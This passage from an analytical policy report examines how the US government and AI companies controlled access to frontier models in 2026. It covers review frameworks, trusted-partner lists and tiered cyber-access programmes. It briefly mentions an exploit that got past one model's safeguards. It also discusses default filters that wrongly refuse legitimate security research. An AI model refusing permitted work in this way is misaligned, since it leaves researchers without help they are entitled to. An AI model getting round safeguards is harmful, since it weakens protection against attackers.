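OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through a milder version of the same process. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to restrict the model to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before release. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

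The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9 (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

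Both episodes made the public wait while selected organisations used a stronger model. OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for a model they had never had, while Fable's users lost access for about 18 days to a tool that some had already built into their work. OpenAI's case also involved no nationality test. The government could look at a list of 20 names, which is easier than sorting millions of accounts, but a small user had no realistic chance of getting on such a list.

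OpenAI cooperated but objected to the process. It said government control of access shouldn't become normal practice, because such control kept the best tools from ordinary users, developers and defenders against cyberattacks. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was reasonable, but that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers."

Critics mainly complained that nobody explained the choices. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, said outsiders couldn't tell why officials had chosen some companies for Mythos and left out others. He thought this put "too much power in the hands of the government", according to The Indian Express. OpenAI didn't name its first 20 customers either. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bipartisan AI bill, complained that appointees were deciding "company by company"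 without a law or any oversight. Officials may have had good reasons for keeping the names private, since a public list would show attackers who had the tools and who didn't, but they could have published the criteria without naming anyone.

When reporters described GPT-5.6 as cleared for release, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) adds that the official cited Trump's executive order of June 2, which set up a voluntary review of new models and ruled out mandatory licences.

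The denial may be legally correct, but it is hard to reconcile with how officials behaved. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick telephoned Altman to warn him against releasing the model without approval. Altman had just seen the order against Anthropic, a competitor. A week after the public release, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary path. A company can still refuse after such a warning, but it would risk a similar order.

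### Costs and security gains

Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published any measurement of how much the restrictions harmed small customers, or of any attacks they prevented. Anthropic's 99% figure measures how well the new classifier stops one technique, which the company says gave attackers nothing new. The shutdown may have had a larger benefit, because for 18 days nobody could find and use a more serious gap in Fable's safeguards. That benefit would be hard to measure even with full access to the company's records.

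The clearest account of harm to a small customer comes from a lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. Legion had built its product development around Fable, and some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. It sued the government on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access to the models, which it had been testing for dangers. Other Claude models stayed available throughout, so Legion's loss was the difference between Fable and the next-best model. As the plaintiff, Legion had an incentive to describe that difference as large, and no outsider has estimated it.

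Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Like Nvidia with its export payments, it had the most at stake but also needed the government's goodwill. It told reporters it was grateful for the administration's partnership in resolving the matter. That left Legion, a small customer, to argue in court that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, which may give a judge grounds to dismiss the case without deciding whether using a model counts as an export.

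## The White House review framework and its list of trusted partners

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. Under the order, AI developers can voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order does not formally restrict anyone, but it gave officials a role in deciding who uses a new model first.

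### What the order asks of developers

The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to design the review: the Treasury, the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The White House's National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's standards institute have advisory roles. A developer that takes part goes through these steps:

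1. It asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, on the basis of classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get early access.

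The partners therefore get access after the 30 days, and the public waits longer. Just Security points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner, limit how long the partners' early access lasts or specify what happens to the government's access afterwards. If the partners had a model for 13 days, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the public could get it 43 days after the government did. That is a long time in this industry. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July and had a stronger model, Astra, by early September. The real delay could be shorter, since a developer can continue its own safety tests while officials do theirs.

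The order has no compute or revenue threshold. Testing for the dangerous ability avoids some of the errors of a size test. In a May letter to the White House, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had recommended selecting developers instead of individual models, arguing that a system's abilities also depend on the computing power and supporting software around the model.

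Because the test is classified, a developer can't apply it to its own model. Officials will share their assessments only "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini notes that officials have no deadline for responding and that a developer has little ability to challenge a designation. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

Officials already had a less secretive way to test models. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give new models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, reportedly with some safeguards reduced or switched off (Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreements with the standards institute that houses CAISI. The June order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models are covered.

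The NSA also has its own uses for a strong hacking model, so it gains something from reviewing models. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes both documents and warns that storing sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also notes that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

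### From the August deadline to December

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4, White House officials went through it with staff from top technology companies.

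The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. There had been no news of its release by early December, so it has probably stayed secret, though the lack of news doesn't prove that.

The administration has also added other bodies and agreements. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On December 3, officials met the signatories of a separate voluntary accord on internal controls: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

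The White House published the results of that meeting. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027. Because the accord covers only very large companies and its main dates are public, a small developer can tell that it has no duties under the accord, but it can't tell whether the same is true of the framework.

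### Open models are exempt, but their developers missed the preview

The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. Three people familiar with it said it would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption should help many small developers, since a start-up that publishes its model's parameters wouldn't have to wait for a review. It should also help small users, who can run such models without an account.

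But *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent when the administration discussed the framework with industry. The two reports are compatible, because officials may have seen no need to consult companies they planned to exempt.

However, the exemption depends on how a developer releases its model, not on the developer's size. The table combines the two reports.

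| Developer | Review of its models | Place in the preview |
|---|---|---|
| Large, with closed models | Yes, if they are capable enough | Likely |
| Large, with open-weight models | Exempt | Likely |
| Small, with open-weight models | Exempt | Unlikely |
| Small, with closed models | Yes, if they are capable enough | Unlikely |

Small developers with closed models are worst off because they get neither the exemption nor the preview, while a large technology company that publishes its model's parameters may get both.

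The exemption is also hard to justify by danger alone. Open models were weaker than the best American closed ones in August, according to Dahlkamp and colleagues, but the gap can narrow. In July, Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released an open model that scored close to the leading American models in independent tests. If an open model reached the threshold for review, officials would have more reason to test it before release, since nobody can recall it afterwards. A defender could reply that an American voluntary scheme can't bind Chinese developers, and that delaying only American open models would lead users to switch to Chinese ones.

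An exemption known only through anonymous sources is also a weak basis for a business plan. A start-up can't cite the exemption to an investor or hold officials to it, and might not hear if officials changed it.

### How an unpublished rule favours those who have read it

A company that knows the rules can plan its launch. Suppose ten start-ups have each built a closed model that is good at finding software flaws, and only one model is strong enough to be covered. If all ten could test their models against a clear threshold, nine would launch immediately and one would wait 30 days, an average of three days each. If all ten have to ask officials and wait 20 days for an answer, the average rises to 23 days. For a start-up that spends $3 million a month, the extra 20 days cost about $2 million.

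The review is voluntary, so a start-up could skip it. But officials forced Anthropic's models offline in June, and the start-up would have to guess how they would react to its own release, while a large developer can call an official and ask.

Large developers may also have helped to write the rules. The order told officials to design the framework "with AI developers". In its June statement on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it was working with the administration on the framework and on "a repeatable process for future model releases" (quoted in Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). A company involved in the design can explain which tests it would find slow or expensive, an opportunity that excluded companies don't have, though this doesn't mean that OpenAI got terms that suited it.

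Secrecy also makes unequal treatment harder to notice. If officials kept one company's model for 30 days and another's for five, the first company could complain only if it knew about the shorter review and what the rules required.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups told Trump in a September 9 letter that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and help them capture the regulator. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen on the left. The letter contains no example of a small developer that lost a customer or delayed a product because the framework was kept secret.

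The harm to small developers is probably modest so far. Few can train a closed model near the leading ones, so few are likely to need the review. The companies that attended the preview may also have learned less than critics assume, because the tests that determine which models are covered are classified. Medium-sized developers close to the threshold and customers waiting for a model under review have the most to lose.

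The administration's published replies mainly address whether it controls releases. In July, a White House official again denied that the government approves releases, telling CNBC that any cooperation is voluntary (Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*). If that is right, the framework's secrecy matters less, because companies that haven't read it don't have to follow it.

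Critics doubt that a company can safely ignore the framework. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, who listed the open questions in October, argues that the June order against Anthropic made the framework "voluntary" in name only. Conner works for a liberal think tank and is openly hostile to Trump, though he concedes that another administration might legitimately have taken the same action against Mythos. His argument is stronger for companies that have seen a competitor punished than for a small developer that officials may never notice.

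Officials have a good reason to keep part of the framework secret. If they published the exact hacking tasks in their tests, a developer could train its model to fail them, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government worries about most. The 28 groups accept that officials may withhold some material. But the White House could keep the tasks secret and still publish the steps of the review, the deadline for each step, the grounds for designating a model and the exemption for open models.

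In early September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it, so a court may decide how much of this the public can see. Under freedom-of-information law, agencies can withhold properly classified records but generally have to release the parts that aren't exempt.

### Who gets to be a trusted partner

Trusted partners can use a new model before the public can. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A bank with early access to a model that is good at hacking can look for flaws in its own systems before criminals get a similar tool. If the terms allow it, a software company could also build a product on the new model while its competitors wait for access.

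AI companies used to choose these early users themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies got access (reprinted in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The White House official's denial was a reply to that report. Both accounts could be partly true, since the order has companies "collaborate" with the government on the choice, and a company that wants to stay on good terms may treat a suggestion as an instruction.

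The order states that early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it gives no criteria for choosing among applicants. The drafters did have some small users in mind, since another provision directs officials to help small institutions such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The only list whose general makeup is known is the one Commerce attached to its June letter on Mythos 5, and it included many of the largest companies in America.

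A list of large companies can still protect small institutions. Suppose 1,000 rural hospitals use the same records software and each have two IT staff. If the software's maker gets early access, finds a flaw and sends out a fix, all 1,000 benefit. If the hospitals got access instead, most wouldn't have anyone to look for the flaw. This is a reason to choose companies that maintain widely used software, but not to choose a large retailer ahead of a small one or to give any partner a head start on commercial products.

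Officials could let the public check this without naming anyone by publishing the criteria, the number of partners in each industry and size group, and the number of applicants they refused. The security explanation would look plausible if 60 of 100 partners supplied software to hospitals and utilities, but not if 60 were large companies with no such role.

Conner gives two hypothetical examples of abuse that the rules would allow. The president could quietly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee, or he could hold back one company's model while clearing the model of a rival in which his family had invested.

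In the best-documented case of a tester losing early access, the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British government's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Anthropic then withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute and offered it only to a group of American organisations. A senior official said the policy applied to every new frontier model. However, the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra before its release. The difference could reflect the date of the request, OpenAI's willingness to disappoint the White House, or officials' preference for one company, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

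### Political motives and changed decisions

The clearest sign of industry influence came before the order was signed. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". The postponement reportedly followed calls from the former White House AI official David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Industry leaders had already assembled at the White House for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*).

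Trump had a text ready and later signed a narrower one, which is evidence that his decision changed. The reported calls are a plausible cause, though he may have had doubts of his own. The narrower text made things easier for every developer, including those that never called him. The episode therefore shows that well-connected people could weaken a rule, but not that they got an exception for themselves.

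The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows a decision and a motive, but it concerns government purchasing rather than safety reviews. The government banned federal use of the company's models and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The administration has defended the designation in federal court, where judges can decide whether the Pentagon had the power to impose it. A ruling on that question wouldn't establish that officials had judged a model unfairly in a safety review.

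The dispute still matters to the framework because the official who decides whether Anthropic's next model is covered works for the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, a department in open conflict with the company. That is a conflict of interest, and because the tests are secret, Anthropic would find it hard to prove bias. But so far there is evidence only of a motive for bias. Anthropic signed the later accord and has continued to release models, which it probably couldn't have done if officials were just trying to shut it down.

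The dispute may also have influenced OpenAI's behaviour. Conner notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, and he thinks the company concluded that refusing would hurt it. But OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to want the contract.

The administration removed a CAISI director who had ties to Anthropic. This staffing decision may show distrust of the company, or an ordinary concern that a tester shouldn't have ties to a firm whose products the centre tests. Showing that the removal affected a model would require a test result or release date that changed because of it. Anthropic says the centre rated its safeguards highly in June, which doesn't suggest hostile testing.

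The plan to promote "national champions", companies that a government supports so they can win markets abroad, gives officials a motive to be lenient. Officials with that aim would be reluctant to delay a leading American model while Chinese competitors caught up. If the government took stakes in AI companies, as has been discussed, it would also have a financial motive, much as it does in chips through its Intel stake. Neither motive is evidence that officials have changed a decision about any model.

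A public log would make such evidence easier to find. Officials could record the dates on which they received each covered model, designated it and finished testing it, and publish the record after the model's public release. Anyone could then compare how long different companies waited. The log wouldn't reveal the tests, but a model's designation would reveal something about its abilities.

### Who could halt a model under a written law

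Several proposals would put powers over dangerous models into law. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced in Congress in 2026, as early attempts. Anthropic has also drafted a bill, and ARI's August blueprint for a federal law includes an emergency power. It matters to small users who could use such a power, what evidence that person would need, and how soon a court could intervene. The table compares the arrangements already in use with Conner's outline for a law.

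| Arrangement | Who may halt a model | Evidence required | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order against Anthropic | Commerce Secretary | None published | No interagency review; lawsuits afterwards |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody, on paper | Classified tests, used only to decide which models are covered | The order gives developers no enforceable rights |
| EU AI Act | European Commission's AI Office | Information from the company and the office's own evaluations | EU courts |
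| Conner's outline | Executive branch, temporarily | Disclosures required by law | Courts, and possibly an override by Congress |

An executive branch official probably has to make the first decision, because a court or Congress may take too long if a model is already helping attackers. The question is how long that decision should last. Legion, the small company that sued over the June order, filed on the eleventh day, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. A right to sue would have done little for Legion if the first ruling had taken a month.

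An automatic expiry date would work better. American courts already use one for temporary restraining orders issued without hearing the other side, which normally lapse after 14 days unless a judge extends them. A law could make an order halting a model expire the same way unless the government proves its case for keeping the model offline. Classified evidence needn't prevent this, since judges can examine secret material in private.

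The evidence should also show that this particular model adds to the danger. Anthropic said that much weaker models could reproduce the exploit behind the June order. If a law required officials to compare a model with others before halting it, they would have to explain why halting one company's model would help while similar ones stayed available. The comparison might take a few days, so in an emergency it could follow the halt.

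A law meant to protect small users should let both customers and developers challenge a halt. A large developer that needs officials' goodwill might prefer a private settlement to a lawsuit, and the settlement could restore access for its biggest customers first. Anthropic, for example, didn't sue in June. Conner wants access to the courts but doesn't specify who should have it.

Conner would apply these protections "regardless of the authority used", which may be the most important part of his outline. If Congress created a new emergency power with these protections but left export controls as they are, officials could keep using export controls whenever the new power was inconvenient. He would also extend the protections to open-weight models, which the White House framework reportedly leaves out.

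Anthropic's draft needs extra scrutiny because the company would be subject to the law it proposes. It has also campaigned on the broader question. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on pacing AI development, listing five elements he thinks legislation needs. Anthropic and smaller developers have similar interests in limiting the government's power, since any of them could receive an order like the one in June. Their interests may differ on the duties that developers must meet. A requirement for $5 million of outside testing would be trivial for Anthropic but could stop a start-up from competing with it. Legislators could accept the company's proposed limits on officials and still write the developers' duties themselves.

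Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. That makes hearings on the framework more likely, and they don't need presidential approval. But a law limiting the president's power to halt models would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

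## AI companies deciding who may use their own models

The company that built a model decides who may use it and how freely, except in the handful of 2026 releases where officials intervened. Anthropic and OpenAI do this most elaborately for computer security, because a model that helps defenders find security flaws can also help attackers. Each company writes the access rules, judges the applicants and earns money from those it admits, and sometimes it also competes with them.

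### From a closed list to graded tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to release to the public, only to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for access while the company was still working on a formal programme. Such lobbying favours companies that already know someone at Anthropic.

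Anthropic introduced the formal programme on October 6. Its *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers with different entry requirements. Anthropic said it would move existing Glasswing members to the highest tier, and didn't mention any new test for them. New applicants to that tier must show that they are authorised to test systems such as power grids, and must identify which of their tasks the tier below would block. Operating critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an applicant.

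OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February with automated identity checks, then added more levels, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls it Daybreak Access and divides it into Blue and Red tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main checks | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration; secure login | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real |
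| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of testing work; background checks; controlled devices | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity check; a physical security key for individuals | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models |
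| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | Stronger verification and access controls | Fewer refusals on more models, and specialised cyber models |

OpenAI applied this system to GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on September 3, 2026, and had classed as its first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in its safety framework. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Under the later Daybreak rules, Red members get fewer refusals on Astra, but Blue members don't. An independent researcher who has passed OpenAI's identity check therefore faces the same filters on Astra as an unverified user. OpenAI says it is working to extend the lighter filters to Blue members. A separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval even for Red members.

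Anthropic gives verified individuals more access. All three of its tiers include Mythos models, so a hobbyist with a passport and a paid account can apply to use a version of the model that about 50 organisations could use in April.

### Whether small applicants get in

An individual can reach only the lowest tier at either company, though OpenAI says "some individuals may have access as an exception" to Red. Individuals can't apply for this exception, and OpenAI doesn't explain how they get it. A well-connected person is more likely to find an unpublished route like this.

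Small security firms have a better chance. Anthropic accepts any one of several proofs for Red Team Access, including a recent credit in the firm's own name for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A firm with none of those proofs needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A two-person company could meet these conditions, but a firm registered less than a year ago would need a CVE credit or an accreditation instead.

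The harder problem is that testing firms work for clients. Anthropic's approval covers a member's own systems by default, and the member needs a separate approval for each service it sells to customers. A bank's internal testing team can start work after one approval, while a small firm that wants to test the bank needs two. The fixed requirements are also harder on small firms, because controlled devices and background checks take time to arrange whether a firm has two employees or 50. The 75-user limit, however, affects only large organisations.

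Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though heavy demand was delaying the Red Team answers. The fast track seems to work for some people. A newsletter by AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. Another applicant received an email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), confirming that Anthropic had adjusted the account's safeguards for the uses described in the application. These cases show that approval is possible, but people who gave up halfway are less likely to write about their experience.

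The best available membership figure is for Glasswing, which had about 200 organisations in June. Neither company's programme page gives a count for the newer tiers. OpenAI said in April that it aimed to reach thousands of vetted defenders, according to Trend Hunter's *OpenAI Grants Verified Defenders Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026), but that target doesn't show how many people were admitted or how many of them worked alone.

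### What the filters cost everyone else

Users without verification get the default filters, which refuse risky requests or, as with Fable, pass them to a weaker model. These filters screen the text of a request without checking whether the user owns the system being tested. The company relaxes some of these blocks for verified accounts, so a verified customer can get an exploit from the same request that is refused for an unverified one.

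This is a blanket control on small users combined with case-by-case decisions about large ones. The tiers for individuals loosen the blanket control, but only for people willing to hand over identity documents. Anthropic also requires most members to accept data retention so that it can look for misuse, which may deter researchers whose work is confidential.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives an indirect measure of how much the filters reduce performance. Like the earlier pair, the public Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. If so, the public version loses about one success in a hundred to the filters.

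That loss is small, but it was measured on scientific tasks, and the filters that matter here target hacking. On the two cybersecurity tests in the same comparison, Anthropic gives a score for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2, so the results don't show how much an unverified security researcher loses. They also don't show what share of ordinary requests the filters wrongly block.

Even a published error rate could mislead, depending on which requests it covers. Suppose 0.5% of all requests concern security, and the filter wrongly blocks a fifth of those and nothing else. The error rate across all requests is

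$$0.005 \times 0.2 = 0.001,$$

or one in a thousand. An independent security researcher would nevertheless lose a fifth of her work. A useful figure would cover legitimate security requests alone and separate verified users from unverified ones.

Anthropic acknowledges that such errors occur. Dianne Penn, one of its product managers, told Axios at Fable 5's launch that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might go to another model. Anthropic also warns on its programme page that even approved members may sometimes be wrongly blocked.

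### The security case for treating strangers differently

A company with millions of customers can't investigate each one. If it had 100 million accounts and one in 100,000 belonged to a capable attacker, removing the filters for everyone would give 1,000 attackers an unrestricted hacking model. Many of them would use false names or stolen cards, so the company might close their accounts and still not know who they were. A vetted organisation, by contrast, has a legal address, employees who might notice misuse, and a reputation to lose.

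Access for defenders can also protect many people who never use the model. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. The maintainers fixed both. Anthropic reported in June that, by its own count, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, though finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it.

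These examples support giving the model to people who look after important software, but many of those people are small users, including the volunteers who maintain some of the world's most widely used programs. Anthropic has responded with donations, a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security, and a place for maintainers in its lowest tier. If access should depend on how many people it protects, a volunteer who maintains a video software library could have a stronger claim than a large retailer.

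The argument about tracing people has a similar limit, because an individual who has supplied a passport and a live photograph is easy to trace. Lack of supervision is a better reason to keep that person out of the higher tiers. In a company, a colleague can spot misuse and an administrator can cut off a stolen account, while a person working alone has neither safeguard. Whether that justifies refusing every individual depends on how much misuse company controls prevent. A criminal employee can pass a background check, and persistent attackers may turn to open-weight models.

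Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) offers a compromise. It argues that the risk is greatest when users can prompt a model directly, and much lower when they receive only a finished product, such as a patch. A small hospital could then benefit from Mythos through its security software without applying for access. But the hospital would depend on which software companies Anthropic allows to build such products.

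### When the gatekeeper sells a competing product

Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security. In August it began running the product's scans on Mythos 5, while describing the model as "coming soon" to its partners' tools. Anthropic may have been able to launch safely sooner because it controls the product, but it still got a head start over the companies whose access to the model it controls. It doesn't yet accept applications for outside products that let customers prompt the model.

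OpenAI is in the same position. Its Daybreak project includes a security agent that scans code and a programme that lets approved companies, such as Cloudflare and Cisco, build OpenAI's capabilities into their products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. A start-up that competes with the agent has to ask OpenAI for the same approval.

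The best-known refusal was OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several developers. On August 14, 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. SpaceX already owned xAI, which makes the Grok models and competes directly with OpenAI. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models on November 12 and would withhold future models, including Astra, in the meantime.

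In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms through distillation. OpenAI also mentioned a "new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra. It acted when it did because its contract allowed it to cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership, and it gave the longest notice the contract provided.

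Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor users' traffic. Anthropic promised the same day to set aside more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. Anthropic also risked having SpaceX distil its models, but had a chance to win the customers OpenAI was leaving.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal made model access "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. If OpenAI earned, say, $10 a month from each developer who used its models through Cursor and $20 from each who used Codex, it would earn more by withdrawing if more than half of the Cursor developers switched to Codex.

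OpenAI ultimately let Cursor keep access to its models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended the November deadline and announced a new agreement on December 2. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI cited technical progress and stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

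Anthropic had restricted access to its models for more openly competitive reasons in 2025. In June it restricted access for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it, and Windsurf's users lost access as a result. In August it revoked OpenAI's own access after finding that OpenAI staff had used Claude for internal comparisons before a major launch. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, and AI Central's account mentions no safety reason in either case.

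### Telling a safety refusal from a commercial one

The scope of a refusal helps show whom it is aimed at. OpenAI's concern about Astra could justify withholding Astra, but the notice covered all its models in Cursor, including older ones that anyone could buy directly. Constantin notes that developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI themselves. The cut-off was aimed at SpaceX, since it wouldn't have kept a dangerous user away from the models.

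Distillation explains that wider scope better, since a competitor can learn from older models too. But a company could want to prevent distillation for safety or commercial reasons, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards and it takes customers from the original's maker. Musk's admission makes OpenAI's fear of distillation credible, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI worried more about safety or about losing customers.

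It would also help to know whether OpenAI is as quick to drop customers that break its terms but don't compete with it, which would support the safety explanation, or usually sends them a warning, which would support the commercial one. The December agreement fits both explanations, because OpenAI may have obtained real protections, a better price, or both. An outsider would need to see the protections to tell which, but OpenAI has described them only in general terms.

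SpaceX was large enough to negotiate, but the developers who relied on Cursor, whom OpenAI called the people most affected, had no part in the talks. European law wouldn't have helped them much either. Its cloud-switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off (The Next Web, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026).

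Anthropic and OpenAI have already published criteria for their security tiers. OpenAI's leave more room for judgement than Anthropic's, which are quite specific. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a famous company can demonstrate more easily than an unknown researcher. OpenAI does state that a contract or purchase can't guarantee access, so big spenders at least don't get it automatically.

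Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days, but its programme page offers no appeal to anyone outside the company. The company also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Written reasons for a rejection would help honest applicants correct mistakes, though attackers might also learn from them what to fake. An independent reviewer could see the full reasons and give the applicant only a summary.

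Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and government, might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. It didn't propose that this body hear appeals. For now, the US government is the only outsider described as having a role in admissions. It helps review the highest tier, and it has its own interests.

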